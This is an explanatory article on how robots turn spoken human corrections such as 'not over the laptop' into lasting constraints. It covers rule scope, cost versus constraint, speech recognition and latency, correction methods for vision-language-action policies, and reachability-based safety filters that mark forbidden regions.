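# Learning robot constraints from spoken human corrections

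## What a correction tells a robot and what it leaves open

Robotics research on learning constraints from spoken corrections aims to turn a remark that someone makes while a robot is working into a lasting limit on what the robot does. The remark is usually short. For example, a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, its planned path crosses an open laptop, and its user says "not over the laptop". The arm should take the cup around the laptop now, and also tomorrow, when the laptop is somewhere else and nobody is watching.

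A correction is something a person says during or just after a robot's action to change how it acts. (Older work also uses the word for a push on the arm.) It differs from an instruction like "bring me the coffee" because the robot is already moving, and much of the correction's meaning depends on that motion. The user can say "Not over the laptop", with no verb or mention of coffee, because the arm is already carrying the cup. This makes the correction quick to say, but it is hard to store for later use because the words don't describe the motion they depend on.

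### Four words, many possible rules

A rule's scope is the set of objects, actions, places, people and times it applies to. The user's four words specify very little of that scope.

| Open question | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which objects? | This laptop | All electronics, or anything that water damages |
| Which relation? | Directly above | Above or anywhere near |
| Under which condition? | Only when the arm carries liquid | Whatever the arm carries |
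| For how long? | This one pass | Until someone withdraws the rule |
| How strictly? | Avoid it if the detour is short | Never, even if the coffee does not arrive |
| For whom? | This user | Everyone who shares the desk |

A robot that misjudges which objects a rule covers can learn a rule that is both too wide and too narrow. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes nearly the same scene. A person demonstrates keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop, and the robot learns "avoid laptops" when the person meant to keep liquids away from things that water can damage. Both rules fit the demonstrations, but "avoid laptops" makes the robot take a needless detour when it is carrying a dry cloth and doesn't stop it from carrying coffee near a phone.

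The relation and the condition are just as unclear. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a system that chooses among 12 spatial relations, including above, under and around. For a cup of water and a laptop, it produces three separate limits: the gripper may not enter the space above the laptop, it must approach the laptop cautiously, and it may not tilt the cup freely. The system extends the laptop's shape upward beyond the robot's reach, so the first limit applies at any height. A dry sponge may pass over the same laptop. A language model proposed the limits from the names of the objects, and no user corrected the arm. A person who says "not over the laptop" could mean any one of these three limits, or all of them.

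In *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022), how long a correction lasts depends on its type. The planner drops an intermediate goal once the arm reaches it, but adds "stay away from" an object permanently. "Permanently" seems to mean until the end of the task, since the algorithm begins with an empty list of such additions and runs until the task is done. On the question of whom a rule applies to, *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) points out that people want different things from the same robot, and that what one person wants can change from task to task and even from day to day.

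The user may not notice that any of this is unsettled. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system in which a language model edits the list of things a robot takes into account when it plans. In one simulated test sequence, an arm carrying coffee already keeps away from a laptop. A phone then appears so close to the laptop that the same detour clears both, and the user is satisfied. When the laptop is removed and the phone stays, nothing on the list makes the arm avoid the phone. The language model widens the laptop entry to all electronic devices only after the user says, "Don't spill on my phone too." The designers built the sequence to expose this problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Still, correct motion is only weak evidence that a robot has learned the right rule.

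### Constraints, costs and rules

How strictly a robot follows a correction depends on whether it represents the correction as a constraint or a cost. A constraint is a condition the robot must not violate, however useful a violation would be. A cost is a penalty the robot weighs against its other aims, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

An example shows how a penalty differs from a constraint. Suppose the direct path over the laptop is 60 cm long, the detour is 90 cm, and the planner adds one point per centimetre and picks the path with the lowest total. If crossing the laptop adds 20 points, the direct path totals 80 and the arm still goes over the laptop. If crossing adds 40 points, the direct path totals 100 and the arm takes the detour. Now someone puts down a box that lengthens the detour to 120 cm. The direct path has the lower total again, so the arm carries the coffee over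 the laptop although nobody has withdrawn the correction. Under a constraint, the arm would take the 120 cm path, and it would have to stop if every path around the laptop were blocked.

Neither form suits every correction. An absolute prohibition is a poor fit for "a bit slower, please", and a pacemaker patient who says "keep the magnet away from me" does not want the robot to weigh that request against other goals. Researchers also use the words "cost" and "constraint" loosely. Sharma and colleagues use "constraints" for terms in a sum that their planner minimizes, which makes them costs. Brunke and colleagues use actual constraints, defining a set of safe positions and modifying any command that would take the arm out of it.

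A system can also lose a correction's strictness when it interprets the words. FLEX uses a correction to identify which properties of the scene matter, and learns from demonstrations how much each one matters. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that if a user says "stay even further away from the laptop", the words "even further" have no effect.

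A rule is a constraint or cost that the robot keeps after the correction that produced it. It can be a forbidden region, a learned weight, or a line of text or code in memory. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), for example, a wheeled robot turns "Avoid the dog toys and the laundry" into a forbidden region. A stored rule can still be wrong. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) observes that most systems take a verbal correction as valid teaching, and proposes treating any factual claim in it as a hypothesis until the robot's observations support or contradict it.

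### This motion, this task, or every later task

A correction may apply only to the current motion. In *No, to the Right*, Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023) used a robot arm that a person steers by joystick. When the user says "tilt down a little bit", the system changes what the joystick's directions do so that the user can make the small rotation. The system puts each correction on a stack, and the user presses a button to remove it once the arm has done what was needed. It makes sense for this correction to expire then. The same is true in *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections* (2022), where a robot told to "reach the cuboid" heads for the red one and the operator adds "sorry, the blue cuboid". The operator has clarified which object was meant, but has given no reason to prefer blue cuboids in later tasks.

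A correction can also change the task. In the work of Losey and colleagues, when a person pushes the robot's arm closer to one table, the arm also passes closer to a second table later in the same task without another push. Some methods carry the change over to the next attempt. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) cites a robot that moves through the corrected points of its path the next time it does the same task.

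The broadest effect a correction can have is to change how the robot does all later tasks. If the person said "not over the laptop" to prevent spills, the rule should also hold when the arm carries soup or waters the plant at the back of the desk. The robot must then store the rule separately from its plan for fetching coffee, along with a way to tell when the rule applies.

Grammar is little help in choosing among these. "A little higher" and "not over the laptop" are both short phrases without a verb or any mention of time, yet most people would expect the first to lapse within seconds and the second to last. If the arm drops the laptop rule too soon, the user sees it go over the laptop again and repeats the correction. Keeping "a little higher" for good may be harder to notice, because the arm carries everything only slightly too high, and eventually nobody may remember why.

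### The models between the sentence and the arm

A robot's policy is whatever determines its next action based on its current situation, which may be represented by joint angles and object positions or by raw camera images. Some policies are planners that search for the best-scoring path, and others are neural networks trained on examples. A correction can affect how the robot moves only by changing the policy, its inputs, or its outputs.

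The language model interprets the correction, or writes rules and code from it. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the model receives the user's words, a description of the surroundings and the effect of any push the user gave. It returns the features that the words concern, which are measurable properties of a motion, such as its distance from a laptop. For each feature, it also returns how precise the words were about it and how far to shift its weight, the number that sets how much the feature counts. A model that handles only text cannot see the desk, so another part of the system has to list what is on it.

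A vision-language model, which relates images to text, can label the objects a robot sees. The system of Brunke and colleagues cuts camera images into segments and uses a model called CLIP to convert each segment into a list of numbers. It does the same with the names in a catalogue of object categories, then gives each object the name whose numbers match best. This is one form of grounding, which means linking words to particular objects, places or motions that the robot can sense or control. If the system labels a laptop as a book, a correct rule about laptops will not protect it.

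A vision-language-action policy, or VLA, merges these steps by turning camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions. According to *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026), such models aim to combine understanding the words with producing motion the robot can physically carry out, but balancing open-ended reasoning against reliable execution remains hard. Corrections are also harder to apply to a VLA because, unlike a planner, it usually has no place where a person could enter or inspect a forbidden region or a weight. The rule then has to be added through the instruction text, more training, or a separate controller that checks the actions before the robot executes them.

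### From pushes to speech

The idea that a robot can learn something lasting from an interruption draws heavily on work on physical contact. Robots that worked next to people used to treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gave way but returned to its original path when the person let go, so the person had to keep pushing until the task was over. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that people push on purpose, because the robot is doing something wrong, so the push carries information about what the robot should be aiming for. Their arm used the difference between its planned path and the path the push implied to adjust the weights in its objective, then replanned the rest of the task.

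Ten participants, all with technical backgrounds, tried this in three tasks, including one where a cup's path led over a laptop. They needed less force and less time to correct the learning arm than to correct one that always went back to its plan. They also rated the learning arm higher for understanding what they wanted (5.1 against 1.7 on a seven-point scale), but did not find it more predictable. One participant had the impression that a hard enough push sometimes switched the robot into a different mode.

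The result is good, but the researchers had already settled the hardest question, what a push means, when they designed the tasks. In each task the arm could adjust only two features, its velocity and one that the researchers had picked. A sideways push in the laptop task could therefore hardly mean anything except "further from the laptop" or a change of speed. Bajcsy and colleagues say that real tasks involve more features, and that when to carry a learned objective over to new tasks "remains open".

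Systems for correcting robots adopted language gradually. According to Cui and colleagues, an early system by Broad and colleagues could map a spoken correction only to meanings its designers had fixed beforehand. Sharma and colleagues trained a model to turn a sentence and a camera image into a cost map, in part because joysticks and hand-guiding require practice and the user's full attention. Much of their training language still came from templates. In 2023, Cui and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 only to decide whether an utterance depends on the objects in the scene, as "pick up the book" does and "tilt down a little bit" does not. Their system matched every new sentence to the nearest one in its training data.

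Since then, language models have become more central. Abi Nader and colleagues use one to interpret free-form remarks without training it for the particular task, and FLEX lets one rewrite the robot's list of features. Some of this work still doesn't use speech. The 12 participants who corrected the FLEX robot typed their corrections while watching it in simulation.

### What words add to a push

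A push shows the robot a better path in exact physical detail, but not why the path is better. It also rarely changes just one thing. Someone who shoves the arm sideways, away from the laptop, may also lower the cup, slow it down and bring it closer to the edge of the desk. In a driving example from Abi Nader and colleagues, the same nudge of the steering wheel could mean that the user wants to avoid a construction zone, change lanes or stay close to the puddles. Adding "Stay far from the cones!" makes it clear that the user wants to avoid the construction zone. Losey and colleagues had used pushes without words, updating only the feature that best matched the push, but that method guesses at an intention that the person can state in a sentence.

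Words can also give the reason for a correction. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the example in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, identifies the object and the harm. From the harm, a listener can work out most of the rule's missing scope: it is about liquids, it covers other things that liquids ruin, and it will still apply tomorrow. "Not over the laptop" is less informative because it gives an object and a relation but no reason, so the robot has to infer one or ask.

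A spoken correction may not correspond to anything the robot can measure. "Stay away!" identifies no object, and even "not over the laptop" gives no distance in centimetres. Experiments outside robotics suggest that whether language or demonstration teaches better depends on the circumstances. With artificial agents, *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found that demonstration worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones. *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that demonstration holds up better than explanation when teacher and learner stop perceiving the same things. The teachers who explained had to change their vocabulary. Words for shapes made up 11.1 per cent of what they wrote under full visibility but 0.2 per cent under partial visibility, where they relied more on words like "bottom" and "right". A robot and its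 user also often perceive different things, without the user knowing it. For example, "Not over the silver one" is clear to anyone who can see the desk, but useless to a robot whose list of objects doesn't include colours.

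## Hearing the correction and changing the motion at once

When a user says "not over the laptop," the robot has to transcribe the speech, work out which object and which part of the motion the user means, and change its next action while the cup is still moving.

Some experiments on verbal corrections use text instead of speech. People typed their corrections to the FLEX robot, and Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) wrote the corrections in *What Can One Sentence Fix?* after watching a failed attempt. Two systems from 2024 used speech. In *Vocal Sandbox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2024), eight non-experts talked for 23 hours in total to a robot arm that helped them pack gift bags. In *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), operators with no background in robotics research spoke corrections into a microphone near a two-armed robot while it worked.

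### From sound to text

The usual measure of a speech recognizer is its word error rate, the number of errors in the transcript as a percentage of the words spoken. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), which compares dictation systems rather than robots, reports rates of only 0.8 to 2.5 per cent on clear speech. Whispering made little difference to several systems, but it raised the error rate of one setup from 1.0 to 42.9 per cent. That setup ran the recognizer Whisper behind a detector that passes on only what it classifies as speech, and the detector discarded much of the whispering before it reached Whisper. Someone who corrects a robot quietly, so as not to wake a child, might get no reaction and not know why.

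A low error rate can also hide the errors that matter most for corrections. Suppose the recognizer drops one word from "not over the laptop". The error rate is 25 per cent whichever word it drops, but the correction still works without "the", while dropping "not" turns it into an instruction to do what the user wanted to prevent.

Robots also have to listen in worse conditions than dictation software. *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (2026), a survey of speech recognition on robots, lists machinery, wind and several people talking at once among the unsolved problems. A robot that talks may also pick up its own voice unless it filters it out of the recording, according to *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management* (2025). In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) ran four leading recognizers on eight public datasets that included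 accented, noisy and spontaneous speech. The four had similar scores on standard benchmarks but differed significantly on these datasets, including in their tendency to produce words that nobody had said. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a recognizer will correctly transcribe a shout across a kitchen.

One remedy is to repair the transcript in a later step. The language model's prompt in *Vocal Sandbox* includes a warning that the speech-to-text engine is imperfect, with the example that "put the carrots in the back" probably means "in the bag". *Pragmatic Embodied Spoken Instruction Following in Human-Robot Collaboration with Theory of Mind* (2024) gives some evidence that this works. Its system used Whisper's transcripts, errors included, but also reasoned about what the person was trying to do, and it inferred the goal of spoken instructions more accurately than the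 models it was compared with.

It is less clear that the remedy suits corrections. A model that repairs a transcript picks the most plausible reading for the situation, but people correct a robot when it has misjudged what is plausible. The arm was going over the laptop because the robot had rated that path best, so a model that makes the same assumptions about the task will also rate a transcript that wrongly reads "over the laptop" as plausible.

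### How far the arm travels before it reacts

Many speech recognizers can produce text word by word, but *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management* notes that they often wait for a pause before they return anything. A language model then has to interpret the text, and a planner may have to find a new path. If, for illustration, all this takes 1.2 seconds and the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second, the arm travels 0.30 metres before it reacts, which is about the width of a laptop. If the user speaks when the cup reaches the edge of a laptop, the cup will cross the whole laptop before the arm reacts, and the correction may affect only the return trip.

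Faster models would shorten this distance, and so would slowing the arm. If the same arm slowed to 0.05 metres per second as soon as the robot detected a voice, before interpreting any words, it would travel 6 centimetres in those 1.2 seconds (also an illustrative figure).

Shi and colleagues use a version of this idea. The user first says "stop" or "pardon" to interrupt the robot, then gives the correction. The robot only has to react quickly to a single word that needs hardly any interpretation, and it can take longer to process the correction. However, the user has to remember to speak in two steps, which people may not do when coffee is about to spill on a keyboard.

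Vocal Sandbox mostly avoids the problem by asking for approval before the arm moves. According to Stanford HAI's *Making Robots Real Partners in Daily Life* (2024), a screen shows each step of the plan and the curve the arm will follow, and the user has to say "OK" before anything happens. A one-second delay does no harm while the arm is still. But this only helps with problems the user can spot on the screen, and the path over the laptop may look fine there until the cup is full.

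In *ProVox*, a follow-up in which the robot also proposes its own next steps, Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues (2025) gave the participant and the supervisor each a software switch to halt the arm. They also provided two hardware emergency stops, and the controller limited the contact force to 40 newtons. They seem right not to have relied on speech for safety. A spoken correction can improve a motion, but it has to pass through the recognizer and the language model, which creates too many points of failure for it to serve as an emergency stop.

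### What "that" and "there" refer to

Even a perfect transcript may not identify the object a person means. In "not over that," the meaning of "that" depends on where the person is looking or pointing, or on what the arm is about to cross. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not handle pointing and other gestures well, so its users have to put everything into words.

Vocal Sandbox can ask the user for help instead. It keeps a list of known objects, and its language model turns each command into a function and an object from the list. For example, "Grab the gummy" becomes the pick-up function applied to the candy. When the user mentions a toy car that the robot cannot identify, the robot asks the user to show it one, and the user clicks on the car in the camera image. The click serves the same purpose as pointing at the car, but the user has to turn to a screen to make it.

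When the correction is a prohibition, the list of functions is a bigger obstacle than the list of objects. In the gift-bag version, the language model starts with five functions: go to an object, pick it up, close the gripper, open it, and return to a resting position. Users can combine these into new behaviours like "pack", but no combination means "never pass over this". The instructions also tell the model to respond as best it can even when unsure. "Not over the laptop" therefore has no accurate translation at the start, and the user would have to notice a wrong one on the screen.

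Robots can also misread words that do identify an object. Kwon and colleagues tested two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tasks with instructions they had not trained on. The policy misread a relative reference in about half of the instructions that led to failures. "The middle bowl" meant the middle one in a row on the table, but the policy took the bowl in the middle of the camera image. "The back bowl" meant the one nearest the robot, but the policy took the one on the left. These instructions were given in advance, but a correction such as "no, the middle bowl" would depend on the same grounding and would probably fail in the same way.

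Adding a general vision-language model did not solve this in 2024. When Shi and colleagues used GPT-4V to choose the robot's instructions, its outputs included a false report that the robot had picked up a sponge still on the table and an instruction to lower the gripper when it was already touching the surface. Newer models are better at interpreting meaning. Kwon and colleagues cite early tests in which GPT-6 Astra, used as a robot policy, was strongest on tasks that depend on understanding what the user wants.

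### What the moment of a correction reveals

The robot also has to decide which part of its motion a correction is about, and the timing of the correction is a clue. If the user speaks as the arm swings towards the laptop, the problem is probably the path, but if the user says nothing until the cup tips, it is more likely the tilt.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested whether a robot can learn from the timing of physical corrections. 120 people each spent an hour supervising a robot arm as it placed blocks of four shapes into holes of matching shape and colour. They could take hold of the gripper and redirect it at any time. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that their bonus depended on its success, but it followed paths planned in advance, some of which ended slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour.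 People intervened in slightly under half of the 7,435 episodes.

The researchers first trained a neural network to predict when someone would step in, based on seven features of the arm's motion. These included how directly the arm was heading for its goal and how closely it followed the path an observer might expect. They then used the network in reverse to infer the goal from the moment of the correction. With all goals equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

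P(goal | moment of correction) ∝ P(moment of correction | goal).

For example, suppose the arm is heading for the red hole and the person grabs it after three seconds. Suppose also that someone who wanted the red hole would have a 2 per cent chance of intervening at that moment, and someone who wanted the blue hole a 20 per cent chance. If those are the only two candidates, the blue hole is now ten times as likely as the red one, with a probability of about 91 per cent, before the person has moved the arm.

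The method combined this estimate with where the person had gripped the arm and the direction of their first movement. The combination located the goal better than timing or position alone, but only when the analysis excluded corrections made in the last tenth of the motion. When the researchers included those, it did worse than position alone. Many participants waited until the arm was close to the board, and by then the position of their hand already indicated the goal. Timing also did not help refine the goal estimate after the person let go, because people usually released the gripper very near the right place.

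Timing helped the robot guess sooner what a person wanted, but it did not help the robot work out exactly where the limits lay. Wang and colleagues suspect that their task was too simple to show a benefit there. The study also gives a reason not to read too much into an early correction. In earlier work with the same data, the group had found that people step in sooner, and sometimes without need, when the robot seems more competent.

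When a correction is spoken, the robot first has to work out which moment it refers to. The transcript arrives too late to mark that moment, because the user has to finish the sentence and the recognizer has to process it. Even the first sound of the voice comes after the user has noticed the problem and found the words. Shi and colleagues allow for this by also saving the two seconds before each intervention. At an illustrative speed of 0.25 metres per second, the robot moves half a metre in that time, which is enough to include the mistake but also a good deal of motion the user had no objection to.

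### Replacing the robot's next instruction

In the 2023 shared-control system of Cui and colleagues, the user's words changed what the joystick did while the user kept steering. A slow or wrong interpretation did limited damage because the user could let go of the stick. The drawback of shared control, as Shi and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues both point out, is that a person has to take part every time.

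*Yell At Your Robot* aimed to remove that dependence. Its robot runs two policies. The upper one uses recent camera images to choose a short instruction, such as "pick up the bag", about every four seconds. The lower one turns that instruction and the current images into joint movements. When a person speaks, their sentence replaces the upper policy's instruction, so the lower policy carries out "move a bit to the left" without any planning or retraining.

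The lower policy can only do this if it has learned what such sentences mean. To collect examples, operators said aloud what they were about to do and then did it by remote control, and Whisper transcribed the recordings. The operators pressed one pedal for ordinary instructions and another for corrections, so the researchers could remove the stretch of motion before each correction from the training data. The robot would then learn the recovery without the mistake. For packing three objects into a small plastic bag, the researchers collected 1,170 demonstrations containing 1,054 different commands.

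Spoken corrections raised success rates at the stages of bag packing by 25 to 50 percentage points, with 20 trials for each result. The gains were 30 to 45 points for preparing trail mix and 15 to 25 points for cleaning a plate. The researchers then retrained the upper policy on the corrections, but not the lower one. With no one speaking, the retrained robot did 20 to 45 points better than the original at packing and 15 to 25 points better at cleaning. It had started generating its own instructions, such as "open the gripper wider", before trying a grasp again. The corrections added less than 5 per cent to the training data for packing and about 11 per cent for the plate.

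These 2024 results concern skill, and the same design would probably handle a prohibition less well. The researchers list the 50 most useful commands for the packing task, and all of them describe a movement to make, such as "move to the left" or "shake the bag". The user would have to translate "not over the laptop" into a movement like that, and the reason for it would be lost. The upper policy also chooses its instructions from images alone, with no record of what the user said earlier, so once the corrected movement is over, it can send the arm straight back towards the laptop.

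Retraining doesn't quite fix this. It makes the robot more likely to produce the corrected behaviour in similar-looking situations, which can be enough for a better grasp, but it doesn't give anyone a condition to inspect or enforce. Shi and colleagues also observe that their robot was far from perfect even when a person chose its instructions, and they conclude that further progress has to come mainly from the lower policy.

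Kwon and colleagues see later work as part of the same line, including π0.7, a general-purpose robot policy from 2026 that they describe as trained to follow coaching. Such a policy can accept a correction that changes the target or the whole plan, but only if it has been trained to. Most people who watch a robot fail have to work with the policy it already has.

### Correcting a policy without retraining it

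Kwon and colleagues therefore asked how one sentence can help a VLA whose weights stay fixed. They first ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on the 90 tasks of LIBERO-90, a simulated benchmark with 74 distinct instructions. OpenVLA-OFT failed at least once on 73 of the instructions and π0.5 on 60. One annotator assigned each of these 133 cases to one of four failure modes.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
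| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task misunderstanding | The policy misreads a relative reference, such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | It takes the wrong object although the instruction names the right one | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | It reaches the right target but moves too far, not far enough or with the wrong force | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | It completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

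Their method, CorrectVLA, is only meant for execution misalignment, where the robot has the right target and plan and only the size of a movement is off. A person watches one failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model, GPT-5 mini, splits each clause into four parts:

- the dimension of movement, which can be one of three directions in space, one of three rotations or the gripper (here, vertical);
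- the direction along it (down);
- a size, which must be "slightly", "more" or "much" (more);
- a time window (from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds).

The size becomes a fraction of the largest step the controller can take. "Slightly" means 0.3 to 0.5 of that step, "more" means 0.5 to 0.8, and "much" means 0.8 to 1.0. The system adds the resulting push to the policy's output only within the window, fading it in and out. If two clauses concern the same dimension, the system adds their pushes together. The idea is that the arm needs only a short nudge to reach a position from which the policy can finish the job.

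In simulation, the researchers replayed each task's correction on the attempts that had failed. On tasks the policy had trained on, this recovered 65 of 139 failures and raised the success rate from 93.1 to 96.3 per cent. On the unfamiliar LIBERO-90 tasks, it recovered 33 of 328 and raised the success rate from 27.1 to 34.4 per cent. Recovery was lower there mainly because most of those failures were of the other three kinds, for which nobody wrote a correction. Corrections worked best on tasks that failed the same way every time. One correction recovered 9 of 10 failed attempts to put a bowl in a drawer. Recovery was lowest for closing the drawer, which failed differently on each attempt.

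The physical test is more convincing. The researchers moved the base of a robot arm, so that π0.5 kept missing its grasps. For each failing run of ten trials, they spent 40 to 80 seconds writing one correction and applied it to every trial in the run.

| Task after the base was moved | Without correction | With correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick and place, same object (each of two conditions) | 10/30 | 30/30 |
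| Pick and place, new object | 2/30 | 24/30 |
| Folding a shirt | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Stacking boxes | 0/30 | 0/30 |

The two rows of zeros support the classification, because the policy completed at most one step of either task and a push of any size could not supply the plan it lacked.

The person's contribution also seems hard to replace. When GPT-5 mini watched the same videos and wrote corrections in the same format, it recovered none of the simulated failures in up to ten attempts each. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to trouble judging how large the miss was and when it happened. They used simple prompting and a small model, so a better setup might succeed more often. But they doubt that a stronger model alone would match a person, because in the robot tests they cite, GPT-6 Astra still made errors in lift height, approach angle and timing even when it appeared to understand the task.

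### What happens when the correction stays on

The success rates from simulation assume that the system knows which attempts are going to fail, since it replayed corrections only on those. A robot that keeps a correction has no such knowledge and would apply it to every attempt, including those that would have gone well without it. Kwon and colleagues write the change in the success rate as

gain = p × ρ − (1 − p) × β,

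where p is the share of attempts that fail without the correction, ρ is the share of those failures that it rescues, and β is the share of successes that it ruins.

They tested this on one task, putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. The policy had succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts. When they replayed the correction ("forward a little, down a little", for a fifth of a second) on all 50, it recovered 5 of the 9 failures but lost 8 of the 41 successes. The correction was right for the attempt that prompted it, but applying it to every attempt lowered the success rate from 82 to 76 per cent, a gain of 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06.

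The physical robot applied its corrections on every trial, and they helped a great deal. However, in most of the corrected runs the robot had succeeded no more than two times in ten beforehand, so a correction could do little harm. This suggests that keeping a correction is safest when the robot nearly always fails without it, and that keeping one when the robot usually succeeds should require more evidence.

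The study has other gaps, most of them listed in the paper. One person labelled all the failures, and the researchers wrote the corrections themselves, so nobody knows how well an ordinary user would judge half a second or the difference between "more" and "much". The researchers set the size ranges by hand from a few trials. They also did not compare the method with retrying without a correction. The policy's behaviour varies between attempts, so some of the 98 recovered failures might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

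Kwon and colleagues state plainly that with their method, "Nothing is learned." The robot replays the correction as written, and each new task or change to the workspace needs another sentence. For the arm with the coffee, the correction would be something like "left, more, from 1 to 2 seconds". That would take the cup around the laptop as long as everything on the desk stayed roughly where it was. If someone moved the laptop to the left, the same correction could take the coffee over it.

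## Turning a correction into a forbidden region

A robot can store a correction as a region it must not enter, rather than as a push, and find its own way around. In control engineering, the failure set is the set of robot states that count as violations. A safety filter is a controller that replaces any planned action that would lead to a violation. If a correction adds a region to the failure set, the filter enforces that region as a constraint, whatever policy plans the motion.

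Relying on the policy to follow the rule is less dependable. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai found in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) that writing a safety constraint into a VLA's instruction can have little effect on its actions.

Engineers usually fix the failure set in advance, for example from a floor plan. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024, presented at ICRA 2025), Santos, Li and colleagues let a person add to the set while the robot is driving.

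### From a sentence to an area of floor

The robot starts with a map of walls and furniture, which is its first failure set. After a command such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", the system repeats four steps as the robot drives:

1. It joins all the commands so far into one text and passes this, with the current camera image, to OWLv2, a vision-language model that finds objects from a description.
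2. OWLv2 returns rectangular boxes around the parts of the image that match.
3. The camera also measures depth, so the system can calculate where the contents of each box are in the room and mark that area on the floor. It ignores anything beyond a set distance, because a box may also contain free floor far behind the object.
4. It adds the marked area to the failure set.

The last step never removes anything from the map, so no spoken correction can delete a wall. However, false detections also stay, as does the forbidden area around an object that someone has since moved. Removing a region would need a separate mechanism.

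### States from which it is too late to stop

A moving robot needs room to stop or turn, so the filter must act before the robot touches the tape. Santos and colleagues use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to find every state from which the robot can no longer avoid a violation.

The method starts with a function g(s) of the robot's state s, which includes its position, its heading and sometimes its speed. The failure set is all states where g(s) ≤ 0. Outside it, g can simply be the distance to the nearest forbidden area. A second function, V(s), gives the smallest g that the robot will meet from state s onwards if it steers as well as possible:

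V(s) = max over all ways of steering of (min over all future times of g).

If V(s) is negative, the robot will enter the failure set whatever it does. The full method also assumes that disturbances such as a slipping wheel push the robot in the worst direction, up to a fixed limit.

Suppose a robot is driving straight at the tape and can only brake, at 0.5 m/s². From a speed v, it needs v²/(2 × 0.5) metres to stop, or 0.25 m at 0.5 m/s. V is then the distance to the tape minus the stopping distance.

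| Distance to tape (g) | Speed | Stopping distance | V | Can it still stop in time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.15 m | Yes |
| 0.20 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m | −0.05 m | No |
| 0.20 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.14 m | Yes |

At 0.5 m/s the unsafe zone reaches 0.25 m beyond the tape, while a slower robot may go closer.

While V is positive, the filter lets the robot carry out whatever its planner proposes. When V reaches zero, a safety controller takes over and chooses the action that raises V fastest, assuming the worst disturbance. Santos and colleagues switch while V is still slightly above zero, to allow for delays in the network and the motors.

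### Recalculating while the robot drives

A new region changes V, which takes time to recalculate. The computer divides the possible states into a grid and sets V equal to g at every point. It then lowers V wherever even the best action leads to a lower value, and repeats this until V stops changing.

Santos and colleagues save time with a warm start, which begins from the previous V instead of g. A newly forbidden area of floor affects mainly the states near it, so most of the old values are already right. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) proves that after the failure set grows, a warm start ends with exactly the same V as a fresh calculation. After the failure set shrinks, V is never too high but may stay too low, so the robot may keep avoiding floor it is now allowed to use.

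The proof matters more than the time a warm start saves. In Herbert and colleagues' simplest example, which has only position and speed, a warm start took 6.0 seconds after the failure set grew, compared with 6.4 for a fresh calculation. After the failure set shrank, the warm start was slower, at 9.3 seconds compared with 6.0. Santos and colleagues' system also draws on *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019), whose method reduces computation by updating V only near the change.

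That earlier method treats everything the robot has not yet seen as an obstacle, so new camera images can only enlarge the area where the robot may go. The old V is therefore overcautious but still safe to use until the new one is ready. A spoken correction shrinks the permitted area, so the old V is too optimistic from the moment the person speaks.

In a simulated home gym, where the robot had to avoid a floor mat and weights, the update took 3 seconds. A robot moving at the simulation's top speed of 1 m/s could travel 3 metres in that time. Santos and colleagues gave the command 6, 9 or 12 seconds into the drive. The 12-second command came too late for the robot to avoid the area completely, so the filter could only steer it out as fast as possible. Slowing down at the first sound of a voice would also help here by leaving more time for the calculation.

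### What the filter added in tests

Santos and colleagues compared four versions of the robot in two simulated scenes, the home gym and a hallway with an expensive rug that the robot had to avoid. Two versions used only the obstacles in the robot's map, which records shapes and so does not distinguish a flat rug from ordinary floor. The other two also used the regions from the language commands. In each pair, one version had a safety filter. The researchers also ran three of the four versions on a physical robot in a space with caution tape.

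| Version | Regions from language? | Safety filter? | Home gym | Hallway | Physical robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan-SLAM | No | No | Enters the workout area | Drives over the rug | Cuts through the taped area |
| Safe-SLAM | No | Yes | Enters the workout area | Drives over the rug | No result given |
| Plan-Lang | Yes | No | Collides | Slows, then drives over the rug | Collides with an obstacle |
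| Safe-Lang | Yes | Yes | Avoids everything | Avoids everything | Avoids everything |

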